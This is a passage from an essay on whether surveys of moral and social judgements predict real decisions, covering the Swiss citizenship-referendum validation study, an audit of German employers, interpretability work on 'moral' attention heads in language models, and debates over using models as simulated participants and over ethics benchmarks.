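People sometimes make real decisions that closely resemble vignettes. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and voted by secret ballot. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used these votes to test how well surveys show what influences a decision.

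In 2014, the researchers showed invented applicants to 1,979 citizens drawn at random from the same municipalities. The applicants differed in seven ways, including sex, age, education, country of origin and knowledge of German. Each respondent made ten decisions in one of five formats. The researchers then estimated how much each characteristic changed the chance of rejection and compared these estimates with the effects in the real votes. The errors below are in percentage points, across 21 such effects.

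| Survey format | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Two applicants side by side in a table | 2 | 9 |
| Two applicants, each described in a paragraph | 3 | 15 |
| Two applicants in a table, respondent must choose one | 4 | 21 |
| One applicant described in a paragraph | 4 | 17 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 |
| University students and staff, two applicants in a table, must choose one | 7 | 28 |

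In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best survey format reproduced this gap almost exactly. The match is impressive because the survey and the votes were more than ten years apart, and people might well hide a prejudice from a researcher.

The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflet but did badly, showing no clear effect of origin. Hainmueller and colleagues think respondents paid less attention, since 72% accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% in the best format. This is worrying for trolley research, which often presents one vignette at a time. But moral psychologists can't simply switch to pairs, because Landy and colleagues found that showing two killings side by side can reverse people's verdict on which is worse.

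Even the best survey format predicted that voters would reject only about 21% of the real applicants, when they actually rejected 37%. A survey can therefore correctly measure how much each factor matters and still get the final decision wrong. Suppose a model learned from vignettes that using personal force lowers approval by 20 points, and the effect is the same in real life. The model could still give the wrong majority verdict on the footbridge case if people approve of everything more readily on paper.

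A study of employers in Germany was much less encouraging. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to firms advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they asked the same firms to assess nearly identical applicants in a survey, telling them that these applicants were invented. The survey was completed by 480 firms. A Turkish name had lowered the chance of a real invitation by 7 points, but it made no difference in the survey. Some unfinished college education made no significant difference to applicants' real invitations, but it lowered their assessments by 5 points in the survey.

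Forster and Neugebauer looked separately at employers who were less inclined to give socially acceptable answers and at those who took more time over the survey. Neither group's answers matched the real decisions more closely. Restricting the comparison to firms that took part in both halves of the study did not improve the match either.

They speculate that surveys may predict decisions better when the people deciding have little to lose. That fits these two studies, since a voter has almost nothing to lose by voting, while an interview takes up a firm's time and money. If they are right, surveys should be a poor guide to what people would do on the footbridge, where anyone who pushes risks a murder charge and years of guilt. But the two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a reasonable guess.

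### What would the leaflets be in a moral case?

Hainmueller and colleagues explain that the referendums made such a good comparison because they covered thousands of applicants with different characteristics, and because the researchers knew what the leaflets had told voters. If the researchers had been missing something important, they might have attributed its effect to a characteristic they could see.

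Hospital triage records leave out some of what the doctor knew. A doctor deciding who gets the last ventilator sees how the patient is breathing and perhaps speaks to the family, but the records contain only an age and a diagnosis. If doctors favour patients who look strong, and younger patients tend to look stronger, a researcher with only the records will think that doctors favour the young. Doctors may also be following a hospital's rules instead of their own moral judgement.

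Court cases are better in this respect, because jurors hear the same testimony and a researcher could give survey respondents the transcript. But jurors decide whether somebody broke the law, and may vote to convict a person whose act seemed morally justified.

Neither setting contains many cases like the footbridge. Doctors who take a ventilator from one patient to save two others need the machine rather than the patient's death, so the case is closer to the switch. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy and eating him to survive. The sailors did use somebody's body to save lives, but nobody can tell from a single verdict which features of the case mattered.

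Real decisions are evidence of how people respond on the spot, or at least of what they do, but they don't establish which verdicts are correct. The Swiss constitution forbids discrimination by origin, so a model that matched the referendums perfectly would have reproduced discrimination that voters had no right to practise and that some of them might have rejected on reflection.

### From a lost dollar to a lost life

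Researchers have already staged dilemmas with lost bonuses, lost meals and electric shocks. They could run a series of these experiments, raising the stakes up to the highest level an ethics board would permit. At each level they would measure the gap between what people say about a vignette and what they judge and do when the situation is real. If the gap changed in a regular way, we could extrapolate to cases involving deaths.

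An invented example shows what this would require. Suppose that approval is 4 points lower in reality than on paper when the victim suffers one minute of pain, 6 points lower for two minutes and 8 points lower for four. The gap grows by 2 points every time the pain doubles. To extend this to the footbridge, we have to decide how many minutes of pain are as bad as a death:

| A death counts as | Doublings from one minute | Predicted gap | Approval of pushing, if 51% approve on paper |
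|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 minutes of pain | About 10 | 24 points | 27% |
| 1,000,000 minutes of pain | About 20 | 44 points | 7% |

We can't determine from the experiments which row to use. Many people would reject both rows because they think killing someone differs in kind from hurting someone for a very long time.

The pattern also has to hold beyond the cases tested in experiments. A person might add up minutes of pain but refuse to add once a life is at stake. The experimental data would be the same for this person as for someone who would keep adding, just as verdicts on small numbers can't reveal a threshold at a thousand lives.

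The existing experiments don't yet form a chain, because too much changes between them, and the experiments with mice and Ugandan meals showed gaps in opposite directions. A chain would need to vary only the amount of harm, keeping the kind of victim, the distance and the wording the same. Even such a chain would not solve the problem of consent.

Researchers could partly test the extrapolation by predicting the result of the highest-stakes experiment from the earlier ones before running it. If they were wrong, we would know not to extend the pattern any further. Several correct predictions in a row would give us some reason to trust the next step if it were small, but the step from a safe shock to a death is enormous.

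### Looking inside the model

Researchers could also set human judgements aside and study how the model produces its verdicts. If they could find the part of a language model that makes moral judgements, they might discover which features of a case it responds to and predict where it will go wrong.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested whether the parts of a language model that seem to handle moral content really do, in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They studied 14 models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They focused on attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones.

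To find the attention heads that matter, they used pairs of phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and the same phrase with "Mocking" in place of "Comforting". They ran a model on the worse version but replaced one head's output with its output from the better version. If the model's next word shifted from words like "wrong" towards words like "right", that head affected the verdict. In each model they picked the ten heads that stood out most when they compared moral phrases with neutral ones. Many researchers would have called these the model's moral heads.

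They then tried the same heads on 227 new pairs. Some were moral, and others concerned prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), taste or evidence. Others described good and bad things but involved nobody's conduct. Five people had confirmed the categories without knowing which ones were intended.

The ten heads accounted for the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about the other norms (ratio 1.00, with a margin of error from 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio was 0.90. When Liga and colleagues disabled the heads, the models' preference for the better version weakened by about a quarter for both kinds of pair. The heads even mattered for winning or losing a raffle, which is a matter of luck that no one could be blamed for.

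Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that another program extracts. The features that seemed to respond to moral content mostly responded to the word "morally". They were almost as active for a phrase about a harvest after steady rain that contained "is morally" as for a real moral phrase, and they were nearly inactive for moral phrases without the word.

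A component that affects moral answers may only represent good and bad in general, or detect one word, so finding one does not show that a model contains a moral standard. Anyone claiming that it does needs to compare moral cases with cases about manners or prudence, as this study did.

The results don't show that the models lack a moral standard either. When asked to complete the phrase "is a matter of", they chose the same category as the annotators 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight smallest models, removing or swapping the information about the moral category weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and it weakened other verdicts less or not at all. A model could use the same machinery to apply several different standards, just as a calculator uses the same circuits to add both prices and distances correctly.

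The findings may not extend to trolley cases. The footbridge case requires someone to weigh one death against five, but the phrases were only a few words long, and a phrase about a crying child requires no such weighing. Also, when the models had to choose between two options instead of completing a sentence, the ten heads were clearly important in only about half of the models.

Better methods of this kind could still be very useful. Suppose researchers found that a model's disapproval in the footbridge case depended entirely on the word "push". We would then expect it to misjudge Thomson's handrail variant, where the agent wobbles a rail instead. But this finding would be about the model, and we would still have to study Marta to learn whether she decides in the same way.

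### Why not just ask people?

All the checks that involve human answers face an objection from Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024). They were replying to a proposal to use language models in place of human participants in moral psychology. As Schröder and colleagues summarise the objection, even a model that matched people in almost every case would leave some doubt about the next one. To remove that doubt, researchers would have to ask people, whose answers they could have used in the first place. Schröder and colleagues agree, and want researchers to validate language models against people in every new application.

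This is right if we need certainty about every case. But checking a sample can be enough when we want to know about a large collection. Suppose a model judges 10,000 vignettes and predicts 60% approval on average. Researchers choose 300 of them at random, ask people, and find that approval is 5 points lower than the model predicted. They can then correct the average for the whole collection to 55%:

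corrected average = model's average over all cases + average of (people's approval − model's prediction) over the checked cases

A good model's errors vary less than people's approval does. If they vary half as much, researchers need only about a quarter as many checked cases to reach the same precision, and they don't have to take the model's accuracy on trust.

In *Validating language models as study participants*, Broska, Sun and colleagues distinguish exploratory research, which looks for ideas, from confirmatory research, which tests them, and ask what assumptions each use of simulated participants requires. A model can help with exploratory research, while people still provide the evidence for confirmatory research. Stanford University (2025) mentions using models for pilot studies and for estimating how many participants a study will need. Agrawal and colleagues used the Moral Machine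 network in this exploratory way to find effects that they later confirmed with new participants.

These replies don't help much with the footbridge case. Correcting for the average error across 10,000 vignettes doesn't tell us the error on one particular case, especially an unusual one. We can also ask people directly for their verdict on the footbridge vignette, so we hardly need a model for that. A model would be most valuable for predicting how people would respond on the spot, but we can't stage the case, so we have no human responses to check its predictions against.

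### Is there an answer key?

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, raises a deeper objection to testing models on such cases, which is that a benchmark needs right answers. An image recognition test has them, because there is a fact about whether a picture shows a dog. Trolley cases don't come with right answers, and philosophers devised them to bring out our intuitions and find out why they differ. If a researcher scores a model against the majority of survey responses, the score measures how well the model agrees with popular opinion, not whether its verdicts are morally right.

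This objection doesn't affect a benchmark that is meant to measure verdicts on vignettes, because there is a fact about which options Awad and colleagues' respondents chose, and a model can get it wrong. LaCroix is criticising people who use such a benchmark to call one model more ethical than another, and that criticism seems correct to me.

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which LaCroix wrote with Sasha Luccioni, goes further. It argues that there is nothing to score a model against if there are no moral facts, and that current benchmarks fail even if there are, because the examples that models learn from differ too much from the situations where they will be used. Better collections of cases could weaken the second objection, which is about current methods.

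The paper also repeats LaCroix's claim that moral dilemmas have no right answer "by design", which is too strong for trolley cases. A puzzle can have a solution even if it is hard and its author leaves the solution out. Thomson thought it was plainly wrong to push the man, and used that verdict as evidence about rights. She may have been mistaken, but this was a legitimate use of the example.

Almost everyone also agrees on the answers to some moral questions, such as whether we may torture people for fun. On nearly any view that says there are correct moral verdicts, a model that answered yes would have failed as a guide to them. So a benchmark of clear cases can expose a bad model, but it can't show that a model is right about the footbridge, which is not a clear case.
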